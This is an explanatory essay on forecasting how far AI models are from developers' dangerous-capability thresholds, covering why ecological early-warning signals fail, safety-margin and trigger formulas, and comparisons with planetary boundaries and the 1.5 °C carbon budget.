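# Forecasting the distance to AI capability thresholds, and safety margins below them

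## What a capability threshold is, and why critical slowing down cannot announce it

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish thresholds for a few dangerous abilities, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and test new models against them. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that first learns from a test that its model has crossed a threshold has no time left to build them. The distance to threshold therefore matters. It is the gap between what current models can do and the threshold, measured in test scores, computing power or months.

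Ecologists and climate scientists face a problem that looks similar. Lakes, forests and ocean currents can shift abruptly from one state to another, and for about two decades researchers have tried to anticipate these shifts using a statistical symptom called critical slowing down, which requires no detailed model of the system. There is little reason to expect the same symptom in AI systems shortly before they become dangerous, because a capability threshold is a different sort of thing from a tipping point.

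### Thresholds and tipping points

For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry once it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may then release the model only with strong safeguards against misuse, and it must also guard the model itself more closely. In May 2026, when OpenAI set out its compliance with new laws, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

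A capability threshold is a normative cutoff, because its position depends on how much risk people will accept. Somebody had to choose the novice rather than the graduate student, and 2021 rather than 2024, and somebody has to decide how much help counts as meaningful. These choices rest on a judgment about harm. OpenAI wants to catch abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, also treats the cutoff as a judgment, describing capability thresholds as marking the abilities beyond which a system is "deemed to pose too much risk".

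Developers find the choice hard. Anthropic has described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies. Aviation regulators can at least set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour from data on past flights. AI has no such history, and whoever sets a limit on its risks has to settle "normative tradeoffs", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which comes from an industry body. (Environmental scientists draw lines by judgment too, the planetary boundaries among them.)

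A tipping point is a property of a system, so people can misjudge where it lies but cannot choose it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) defines it as the value of some driver at which a system's current stable state loses its stability and the system moves abruptly to another. A shallow lake, for example, can be clear and full of plants, or turbid and full of algae. As nutrients wash in, the clear state becomes less stable, and at some nutrient level it ceases to exist. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) attributes this behaviour to positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Feedback also makes the shift hard to undo, since the driver usually has to retreat well past the point where the shift began.

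Crossing a capability threshold is also harder to see than a lake tipping, which leaves the water visibly cloudy. In 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether a model had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. Critical covers abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No visible event settled the question. After weighing test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

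### How critical slowing down works

Global Tipping Points (2023) illustrates the mechanism with a ball in a well. Steep sides bring a nudged ball back to the bottom quickly. As the driver approaches the tipping point, the well gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return. At the tipping point, nothing holds the ball in place.

In symbols, let x be the system's deviation from its resting state. Close to that state a single equation covers most of what happens:

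dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The first term pulls x back toward zero at the recovery rate λ. The second represents small random disturbances of strength σ, such as weather over a lake. After one push, a fraction exp(−λt) of the deviation is left at time t, so recovery takes roughly 1/λ. At the tipping point, λ falls to zero and the recovery time becomes infinite.

Researchers can rarely observe λ directly in nature, but it affects both the lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between neighbouring measurements) and the variance of a series of measurements. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both. If measurements are taken at intervals of Δt, each one retains a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the previous deviation. This fraction equals the lag-one autocorrelation, and it rises to 1 as λ falls to zero.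 Disturbances add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2λ times the current variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

In a lake sampled once a day, if the recovery rate λ is 1 per day, a disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its size in a day, the autocorrelation between consecutive samples is 0.37, and the variance is 0.5σ². If λ falls to 0.1 per day, the same recovery takes ten days, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90, and the variance rises tenfold to 5σ².

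*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses the standard equation for the saddle-node bifurcation, the type of tipping point that ecologists most often assume. In that equation, λ is proportional to the square root of the driver's remaining distance to the tipping point. λ has therefore dropped by only 29 percent when the driver is halfway there, and by the time λ has fallen tenfold, the driver has covered 99 percent of the way, so the warning comes late. λ still carries information about position, because the system tips where λ reaches zero. Estimating the absolute distance from λ requires an equation for the system and a figure for the noise, and Rietkerk and colleagues caution that the classical signals do not supply such a distance.

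### Moving the line

Suppose a company tests four successive models for skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, and they score 42, 47, 53 and 58 out of 100. Its safety committee is split between a threshold of 60 and a threshold of 80, which would put the latest model either 2 or 22 points below the line. Any statistic calculated from the scores alone, such as their average, variance or autocorrelation, is the same in both cases. An alarm based on such a statistic can't show how close the model is to the threshold, because it would go off under both proposals or under neither.

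This thought experiment has no counterpart in the lake. Shifting the lake's tipping point would require changing the plants, the algae or the feedbacks between them, and the lake would then recover from disturbances at a different rate. The fluctuations hold information about the tipping point because the same processes shape both. No shared process links a committee's decision to a model's test scores.

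OpenAI moved one of its thresholds when it revised its framework in April 2025. It divided what it had called "model autonomy" into three abilities. It set thresholds for self-improvement and put the other two, long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive independently, on a list for further research. The revision changed the company's obligations without changing any model, so nobody could have predicted it from records of model behaviour up to that month.

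A usable warning therefore has to take the position of the threshold as an input. Even a crude forecast that does this gives different answers for different thresholds. The four scores rise by a little over 5 points per model, so at that rate the next model could reach a threshold of 60, while a threshold of 80 is slightly more than four models away. This forecast may be badly wrong, because four scores are a thin basis for a trend.

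### Where the argument could fail

This argument assumes that people placed the threshold by judgment. If they had placed it, by chance or on purpose, exactly where the system's own dynamics change, the measurements might show it approaching.

Some researchers do see changes of that kind in AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) states this view most clearly, likening the sudden appearance of new abilities to phase transitions such as the freezing of water. There is reasonably good evidence for sudden jumps. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models improve smoothly on average as they grow, but performance on many individual tasks changes sharply with a small increase in size or training.

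Even if the curve has a jump somewhere, the borrowed signals could help only if the jump fell at the threshold, and developers do not choose thresholds by looking for jumps. OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria concerns how abruptly the ability arrives. Critical slowing down also requires a stable state that weakens while a driver moves slowly, and a sharp rise in a test score is no evidence of one. Jumps can in fact make forecasting harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that where abilities can jump, tests on a half-trained model reveal less about the finished one.

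The most likely exception is AI research that accelerates itself, since positive feedback is what creates tipping points in nature. Even there, OpenAI chose a round number for one of its definitions of the Critical level, which is met when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. There may also be a tipping point outside the model, such as in the number of people able to attempt an attack, but its warning signs would have to be sought in data on that population rather than in the model's scores.

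Wherever the threshold is set, critical slowing down also fails as a warning because it describes the return to a resting state, and a steadily growing ability has no resting state. After an unusually good model, nothing pulls the next one back to last year's level, so the equation above has no λ that could fall. Scores do level off as models approach 100 percent on a test, but that level is the test's ceiling, which may be far from any level of concern.

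A rising series of scores would still have high autocorrelation, because neighbouring points on a slope resemble each other. Ecologists subtract the trend first because, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn, it can strongly bias the signals. In AI, what remains after the subtraction is mostly noise in the tests and differences between models. Successive models are separate systems, whereas an ecologist measures the same lake over time. The same review suggests at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and a sequence of such estimates to reveal a trend in them. Few series of comparable model scores are anywhere near that long.

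### Misses and false alarms at real tipping points

The signals have a mixed record even where the theory applies. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports on ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five suffered a heavy mite infestation and collapsed; the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored how well each statistic separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. The fall in average temperature was the best indicator in both datasets, scoring 0.57 on daily readings and 0.66 on 20-minute readings.

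Ten hives are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, but simulations by Proverbio and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Their colony models have a transition at which recovery slows down, but a year of simulated data produced no lasting significant signal at any sampling rate. Signals did emerge with more than 27 years of data, but only after about 1,600 days, too slowly to be of much use to a beekeeper.

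Lakes were the textbook case for the theory. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes and found that only four records fitted the pattern of a true critical transition. Most of the early warning indicators did no better than chance.

Critical slowing down cannot warn of every abrupt change. A large random shock can throw a system out of a state that is still stable, and a driver can move faster than the system can follow. As Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain, λ does not approach zero beforehand in either case, and in certain systems recovery even speeds up before the change. The driver's speed also matters at ordinary tipping points. In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, variance and autocorrelation over time were informative only if the system responded about ten times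 faster than the driver changed. By their rough estimate, the Atlantic's overturning circulation under present warming responds at best about three times faster than its driver changes, and possibly several times slower.

Measurements can also hide the signal. An instrument often picks up a mixture of the weakening variable and stable ones, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the stable part adds a constant to the variance. If that constant is ten times the weakening variable's initial variance, then by their formula the total variance has risen by only 4 percent when the driver is halfway to the tipping point, and has not even doubled at 99 percent of the way. Someone who overlooked the mixture would think the tipping point was further off than it is.

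False alarms are at least as troublesome. If the disturbances grow stronger, variance rises even if the system's stability has not changed. Boers, Bathiany and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for climate records in *Critical Transitions in the Earth System*. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

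Rietkerk and colleagues compare the usual mistake to hearing a car alarm and concluding that there is a burglar, when a passing truck is the more likely cause. In their hypothetical example, which uses a simple model of the Atlantic current, a rising trend in the signal passes the usual test of statistical significance. But the trend is about five times more likely in the version of the model without a tipping point than in the version with one. If experts already thought the version without one was twice as likely, the probability of an approaching tipping point is 8.7 percent, though someone who misread the significance test might put it above 95 percent.

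*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) presents a neural network, trained on simulated systems, that detected transitions earlier and more accurately than the classical signals across 14 test systems from climate science, engineering and biology. This is promising for ecologists, but it doesn't help an AI developer, because the network's only input is measurements, which don't show whether the committee chose 60 or 80 as the threshold.

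### Warnings that use the position of the line

Other kinds of warning are still available. Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve to the threshold to estimate the date, score or amount of computing power at which they meet. A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the dangerous ability appears, such as success at the separate steps of a task that no model can yet complete from start to finish. In expert forecasts, informed people state when they expect a crossing or how probable it is by a given year.

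The fourth kind, a safety margin, can work without a date. The developer leaves a gap below the level of concern and acts when a model enters it. The developer often also uses an alert line, a test result below the threshold, to trigger closer study or preparation. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) runs "early-warning evaluations" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its thresholds.

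## How the distance to a threshold is measured and turned into a warning

To estimate the distance to a threshold, a forecaster needs a continuous measure of ability, the threshold's position on that measure, a rate of improvement, and a rough sense of the error in each. A pass-or-fail test is not enough, because a model far below the threshold and a model just short of it both fail.

Some developers have now promised to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They made this commitment under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. A taskforce of signatories has also discussed pooling the companies' estimates into a single view of the industry, according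 to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a news item from the digital policy project CADE.

### From a score to a date

If ability doubles every T months, models that score x today will give way to models that score x × 2^(t/T) after t months. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

time left = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

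Suppose the best model scores 10 on a test with no upper limit, and the threshold is 80. The threshold is eight times the current level, or three doublings away. At a doubling time of 7 months the models get there in 21 months, and at 4 months they need only 12. (Both rates are close to ones that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has estimated for the length of software tasks.)

Now suppose the developer isn't sure that 80 is the right threshold, and thinks it could be as low as 40 or as high as 160.

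| Threshold | Doublings left | Months left if ability doubles every 7 months | Months left if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 80 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| 160 | 4 | 28 | 16 |

With the threshold at 80, uncertainty about the growth rate moves the forecast date by 9 months. Uncertainty about the threshold moves it by 14 months if growth is slow and 8 months if it is fast, so the two uncertainties matter about equally at this distance.

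An error in the doubling time matters less as the models improve, because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings left. A misplaced threshold shifts the date by the same number of months at any distance. Once the best model scores 40, a threshold of 80 is 4 or 7 months away, depending on the doubling time. But if the threshold should have been 40, the model has already reached it, and if it should have been 160, up to 14 months remain. The growth rate therefore matters most while a threshold is many doublings away, but by the time a developer has to decide what to do, the position of the threshold matters more. An error in the current score has the same effect as an error in the threshold, because the forecast depends only on their ratio. At a 7-month doubling time, a 10 percent error in either shifts the date by about a month.

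The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, advises that a modest gain on a benchmark (a standardised test) may need no deeper study if the model is far from any threshold, because the model would still not be close even if the measurement were far off. Near a threshold, a small gain could be a meaningful step toward danger.

The formula also needs a scale on which doubling makes sense, and a score of 60 percent can't double. One remedy is to use the odds of success. When a score rises from 10 to 80 percent, the percentage doubles three times, but the odds rise 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1, which is a little over five doublings. The forecaster then needs a doubling time for the odds.

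### How wide a margin has to be

A forecast of when a model will reach a threshold is of little use if the developer can't prepare by that date. With a safety margin, the developer starts preparing when a model reaches a trigger score set below the threshold. The gap between the two has to be large enough to cover any rise in the score that can happen before the safeguards are ready.

In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger, so nobody acts. Ability goes on growing until the next round of tests, which sets off the alarm. It grows further while the developer finishes testing and builds safeguards. All this time the true level is higher than the measured one, because the testers have not drawn out everything the models can do. Each of these multiplies the level, so the margin is a factor too:

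margin = 2^(time between tests ÷ T) × 2^(time to test and build safeguards ÷ T) × missed ability

Missed ability is the true level divided by the measured level, and the trigger is the threshold divided by the margin. If ability doubles every 7 months and tests take place every 3.5 months, ability grows by a factor of about 1.4 between tests. If testing and building take another 7 months, it doubles again in that time. With a true level 1.4 times the measured one, the margin is about 1.4 × 2 × 1.4, or 4, and a threshold of 80 needs a trigger of 20. With a 4-month doubling time and the same schedule, the margin is nearly 9 and the trigger is about 9, so the model that scores 10 would already be past it. A developer that fixes its margin as a number, as Anthropic did in 2023 with a sixfold buffer, is therefore also relying on an assumed growth rate.

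How long testing takes depends on the method. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons between models take days, and that a closer look at particular dangerous skills takes up to a couple of weeks. Trials that measure how much a model helps people can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026).

A developer can control the first factor by tying its tests to growth instead of the calendar, so that they come more often if progress speeds up. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as a template for an imaginary company, includes light tests each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the training compute a model would have needed without improvements in method.

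The European code also requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. Signatories have to allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities that tests failed to draw out, and the track record of similar assessments. They must also allow for people bypassing or disabling safeguards, which the formula above leaves out.

Missed ability is the hardest factor to estimate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, approach it by treating the most dangerous level at which a model passes any test as a lower bound on its true level. How far the bound falls below the true level depends on r, the sensitivity of the tests around that level. If r is constant, the chance that the bound is too low by more than d is exp(−r × d).

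If d is measured in doublings and r is 2, the average shortfall is half a doubling, which is the factor of 1.4 in the example. But there is a 5 percent chance that the shortfall exceeds one and a half doublings, a factor of 2.8. To cover this case too, a developer needs a margin of 8 instead of 4 and has to set its trigger at 10.

The same expression gives the chance that tests reveal a past crossing. It is zero when the model is exactly at the threshold, 63 percent when it is half a doubling beyond, and 86 percent at a full doubling. Under these assumptions, anyone who waits for a test to demonstrate the crossing will find out late. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests close to the current estimated frontier and on tests for much more severe abilities, which limit how late the discovery can be. Their analysis simplifies a good deal by putting all danger on one scale and assuming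 that a model never passes a test above its true level, so false alarms cannot occur.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms do occur in practice, and a wider margin produces more of them. Lowering the trigger from 20 to 10 gives an earlier warning, but it also flags every harmless model that scores between 10 and 20, and each of these is then delayed for safeguards it may not need.

How far down to go depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a model with a given score is really over the threshold. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. It is worth acting as soon as

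p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

To turn this into a trigger, leave growth aside for a moment and suppose that the developer's uncertainty about a model's distance from the threshold follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. With the threshold at 80:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|
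| The same | 50% | 80 |
| 4 times | 20% | 45 |
| 19 times | 5% | 26 |
| 99 times | 1% | 16 |

The developer in the third row accepts 19 false alarms for every real crossing among models that score 26, because it considers a missed crossing much worse than a false alarm. If better measurement cuts the standard deviation to half a doubling, the same developer can raise its trigger from 26 to 45 and stop far fewer harmless models at no greater risk.

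Nobody has good figures for the harm done by missed warnings and false alarms, but there is wide agreement that missed warnings are worse. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may send too many models for further study, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. A false alarm does much less harm when it leads to an extra two weeks of testing than when it holds back a finished product. This is a good reason to set the alert line low and keep a higher trigger for measures such as delaying a release.

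Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experiments. They want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, with the usual 5 percent rate of false positives. Behavioural studies often settle for 80 percent, and so miss one real effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and ask for tests that show the effect is below a limit fixed beforehand. Their design sets both error rates at 5 percent, but if a miss is as harmful as they believe, there is a case for tolerating more false positives.

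### Putting a worded threshold on a scale

So far the threshold has been a number, but developers define it in words. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" help for a novice, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) refers to access to the model that would "significantly enhance" someone's ability to cause severe harm. Both phrases describe what people can do with a model, while most tests measure what the model does by itself. Finding the test score that corresponds to such a phrase is the least reliable step in the forecast.

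The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open in its brief on thresholds how to determine that a model has crossed one. In its guidance on testing, the Forum says that inferring risk from test scores is one of the most challenging parts of an assessment, and it leaves detailed advice on when abilities become concerning to future work.

The performance of human experts can serve as a stand-in for a capability threshold. If novices using a model do much worse than people with doctorates on the key technical tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that an important obstacle to an attack remains. This argument assumes that people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk. The comparison is also better at ruling out danger than at showing where it begins. A model that matches virologists on written questions may or may not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory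 work, so expert-level performance is a reasonable trigger for a warning, though it is doubtful that it marks the threshold itself.

METR's template shows how uneven the results can be. For cyberattacks, it translates "could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" into a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A higher tier, for campaigns lasting several days, is set at 40 hours. The gap between the tiers is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at a 7-month doubling time and 9 months at a 4-month one. The choice of eight hours is debatable, but it gives the formula a usable input.

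The template has no such number for chemical and biological weapons. It notes that three developers took precautions because their models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) might have reached the threshold. It then presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the threshold, unless later evidence shows otherwise. Distance is therefore measured to the level at which other developers took precautions, which may be well below the level at which a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

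A more direct approach is to measure how much a model helps people, then predict that for new models. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as how well people do a task with the model divided by how well they do it with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model gives no advantage over those tools. Because trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, they propose a regression that would predict uplift from a weighted sum of scores on several cheap benchmarks, with the weights fitted to past trials. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passes a set limit.

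This is probably the right idea, but there is very little data for it. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine uplift ratios from public studies of dangerous tasks, spread across several tasks. On one of them, drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, two studies of the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found ratios of 2.1 and 1.5. A regression that used several benchmarks to predict nine such noisy ratios could fit them closely even if the benchmarks had no real predictive value. The largest ratio in the list is 2.5, while the review's example of a worrying effect is 5, so forecasting when a model would cross that threshold would require extrapolating well beyond anything yet observed.

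The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the improvement. It is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 1 percent to 5 percent or from 18 percent to 90 percent. If people succeed only with the model's help, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat that case as a warning flag in itself, but a regression can't use an infinite value.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safe substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as a minimum standard, that results on a substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. At exactly a quarter, the typical error in predicting those results is still 87 percent of what it would be without the substitute.

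### Starting from acceptable risk

AI companies can also start from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever abilities cause it. In American aviation, for example, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. GovAI proposes that AI companies set limits of this kind, model how an AI system could lead to harm, and use those models to find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. That level would then help them set the capability threshold.

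For example, if 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack and society will accept one success in a hundred years, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. The capability threshold belongs at the test score where a model's help would raise the chance to that level. If the number of groups doubles, the limit per attempt drops to 1 in 4,000 and the threshold has to be lowered, even if the models haven't changed.

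This approach is attractive because it can make thresholds consistent across domains. GovAI argues that if a company sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately, they may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it. A company can also set a threshold too low if it considers only what a model might make possible and ignores how likely the harm is.

Converting a score into a probability still depends on expert opinion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes, as a preliminary demonstration, a workshop whose participants translated results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, into probabilities in a model of cyber risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole scenarios, because no direct mapping from AI ability to risk is available. Experts estimate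 each quantity in a scenario at five levels of AI ability, first alone and then again after discussing their answers. A scenario can contain tens of quantities, and one with 20 would need 100 estimates, each made twice.

GovAI considers such risk estimates too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company may release a model. It also warns that a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

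## Planetary boundaries and the 1.5 °C carbon budget

Environmental scientists and governments were using chosen thresholds before AI developers published any. The planetary boundaries date from 2009, and the 1.5 °C limit on global warming dates from the 2015 Paris Agreement. Both have been in use long enough to show how well people can measure their distance from a chosen threshold, and what they do once they know it.

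### Boundaries with a zone of uncertainty

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues identified nine processes that a stable planet depends on, including climate change, freshwater use, and nitrogen and phosphorus flows. Researchers track each process with a control variable, a measurable quantity such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) uses one or two control variables for each process.

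Researchers consider the process safe at low values of a control variable and dangerous at high values. Between these is a zone of uncertainty, where the risk is rising but nobody can say exactly where it becomes severe. Researchers set the boundary at the lower end of this zone. The geographer John Dearing explains in *Limits and thresholds* that the gap should, in theory, give society time to react before it reaches a tipping point. The zone is therefore a safety margin. Its width reflects doubt about where the danger begins, whereas the margin formula for AI models also allows for growth during testing and preparation.

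The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million (ppm), which *Assessing coupling interactions in a safe and just operating space* traces to the original proposal. The zone above it ends at the high-risk line of 450 ppm. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives the level in the 2025 assessment as 423 ppm. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 427.7 ppm for 2026, which is more than three quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line.

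*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concentration rose by 15.6 ppm between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 2.6 ppm a year, it would take about 38 years to cross the whole zone and a little under nine to reach the high-risk line. Few AI developers could hope for a margin of 38 years, but nobody had advance notice in the climate case, because the concentration was already above 350 ppm when Rockström's group proposed the boundary. According to Dearing, experts judged in 2009 that the world had crossed three of the nine boundaries, including climate change.

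The answer also depends on the control variable. Climate change has a second one, radiative forcing, the extra heating caused by human activity. The Human Quest, a website that tabulates the 2025 assessment, lists a boundary of 1 watt per square metre, a high-risk line of 1.5 and a current value of 2.97. The current value is almost twice the high-risk line, whereas the first control variable puts climate change inside the zone.

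Only some of the planetary boundaries are meant to prevent a tipping point. Researchers drew on evidence of tipping points to set the climate change boundary, but for land use and fresh water they relied on risks that increase gradually, so there may be no approaching transition to detect through critical slowing down. A glossary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) nevertheless defines all nine boundaries as "thresholds", which could lead readers to assume that each one marks an abrupt change.

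Critics have attacked the placement of the boundaries from the start. In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, called the framework "a misleading guide to global environmental challenges", as the journalist Keith Kloor reported in *About Those Tipping Points*. Dearing lists critics' complaints that the framework treats connected processes as independent, ignores social and economic conditions, and never made explicit how the boundaries were set, which comes close to calling them arbitrary.

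Jon Foley, a co-author of the 2009 paper, replied that the institute's report rested on "two or three straw-man arguments". He added that the concept deserved more scrutiny and that earlier critics had improved it. His reply does little to answer the complaint about where the lines are. In *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) conceded that the division between increasing and high risk "cannot be sharply defined", and that no comprehensive theory can yet identify when one turns into the other. Katherine Richardson told Mongabay (2023) that crossing six boundaries was a wake-up call but did not guarantee disaster, and compared it to a blood pressure reading.

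The comparison with blood pressure is a fair defence. A rise from 120 to 121 does not cause a heart attack, and doctors could have picked a slightly different limit, but patients are better off with a limit than without one. Where the risk is gradual, the critics are right that a nearby value would have served about as well. This is a much stronger objection to treating the boundary as a discovery than to using it as a warning. Three years after Richardson's remark, seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed, according to Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026*.

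### A temperature limit converted into tonnes

Governments negotiated the 1.5 °C limit. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that it is not "some magical climate cliff", and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. Unlike most chosen limits, it has a distance that scientists can state as a remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches 1.5 °C.

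This is possible because warming from carbon dioxide is close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. Each additional tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans also become less effective at taking up carbon and heat, and these effects roughly cancel. Forster and colleagues use a central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. It makes little difference whether people emit those tonnes in ten years or thirty, so the budget follows from a short sum:

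budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne − emissions since the warming was measured

The 2026 update puts average human-caused warming over 2016–2025 at 1.24 °C and projects another 0.10 °C from causes other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and the loss of air pollution that cools the planet. That leaves 0.16 °C before warming reaches 1.5 °C, equivalent to about 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes in the second half of the decade, and the update deducts another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, leaving about 140 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the inputs quoted here.

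The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, made a similar calculation in 2021. *International in 2026* reports that the IPCC put the total budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 2,890 billion tonnes, of which people had used 2,390 billion by 2019. Both assessments give several budgets because the warming per tonne is uncertain and a cautious planner will want better than even odds.

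| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | IPCC (2021), billion tonnes from 2020 | Forster and colleagues (2026), billion tonnes from 2026 | Years left from 2026 at 42 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 340 | 8.1 |
| 33% | 650 | 210 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 130 | 3.1 |
| 67% | 400 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 300 | 30 | 0.7 |

These percentages cover only the uncertainty in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues note that the budgets could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how much other emissions are cut. Once they include further uncertainties, some budgets for a high chance of success turn negative, which would mean the world has already emitted too much.

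The budget in the middle row shrank by 370 billion tonnes in six years. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that. Scientists cut roughly another 100 billion after improved models showed that air pollution had been masking more warming than they had thought, so cleaner air will expose more of it. Higher estimates of recent warming removed a few tens of billions, and a newer set of emission scenarios removed about 10 billion. Roughly a third of the reduction therefore came from better knowledge of how close the world already was to the limit.

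Revisions can also raise the estimated budget. The even-odds budget was 130 billion tonnes at the start of both 2025 and 2026, although people emitted about 42 billion in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that estimated warming had risen by less than expected, which offset most of the year's emissions. A new version of a temperature dataset was part of the reason. The Global Carbon Project's somewhat different estimate fell from 170 billion tonnes, as recorded in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), to 150 billion in the next edition.

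As with AI thresholds, such revisions matter more as the limit gets closer. By the formula, an error of 0.1 °C in past warming shifts the budget by about 220 billion tonnes. That is about 44% of the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes, but more than the whole budget when only 130 billion tonnes remain.

### Forecasts of the crossing

In 2018 the IPCC forecast that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. By 2021 its central estimate was the early 2030s. Forster and colleagues now put the crossing at around 2030, about a decade before the midpoint of the 2018 range.

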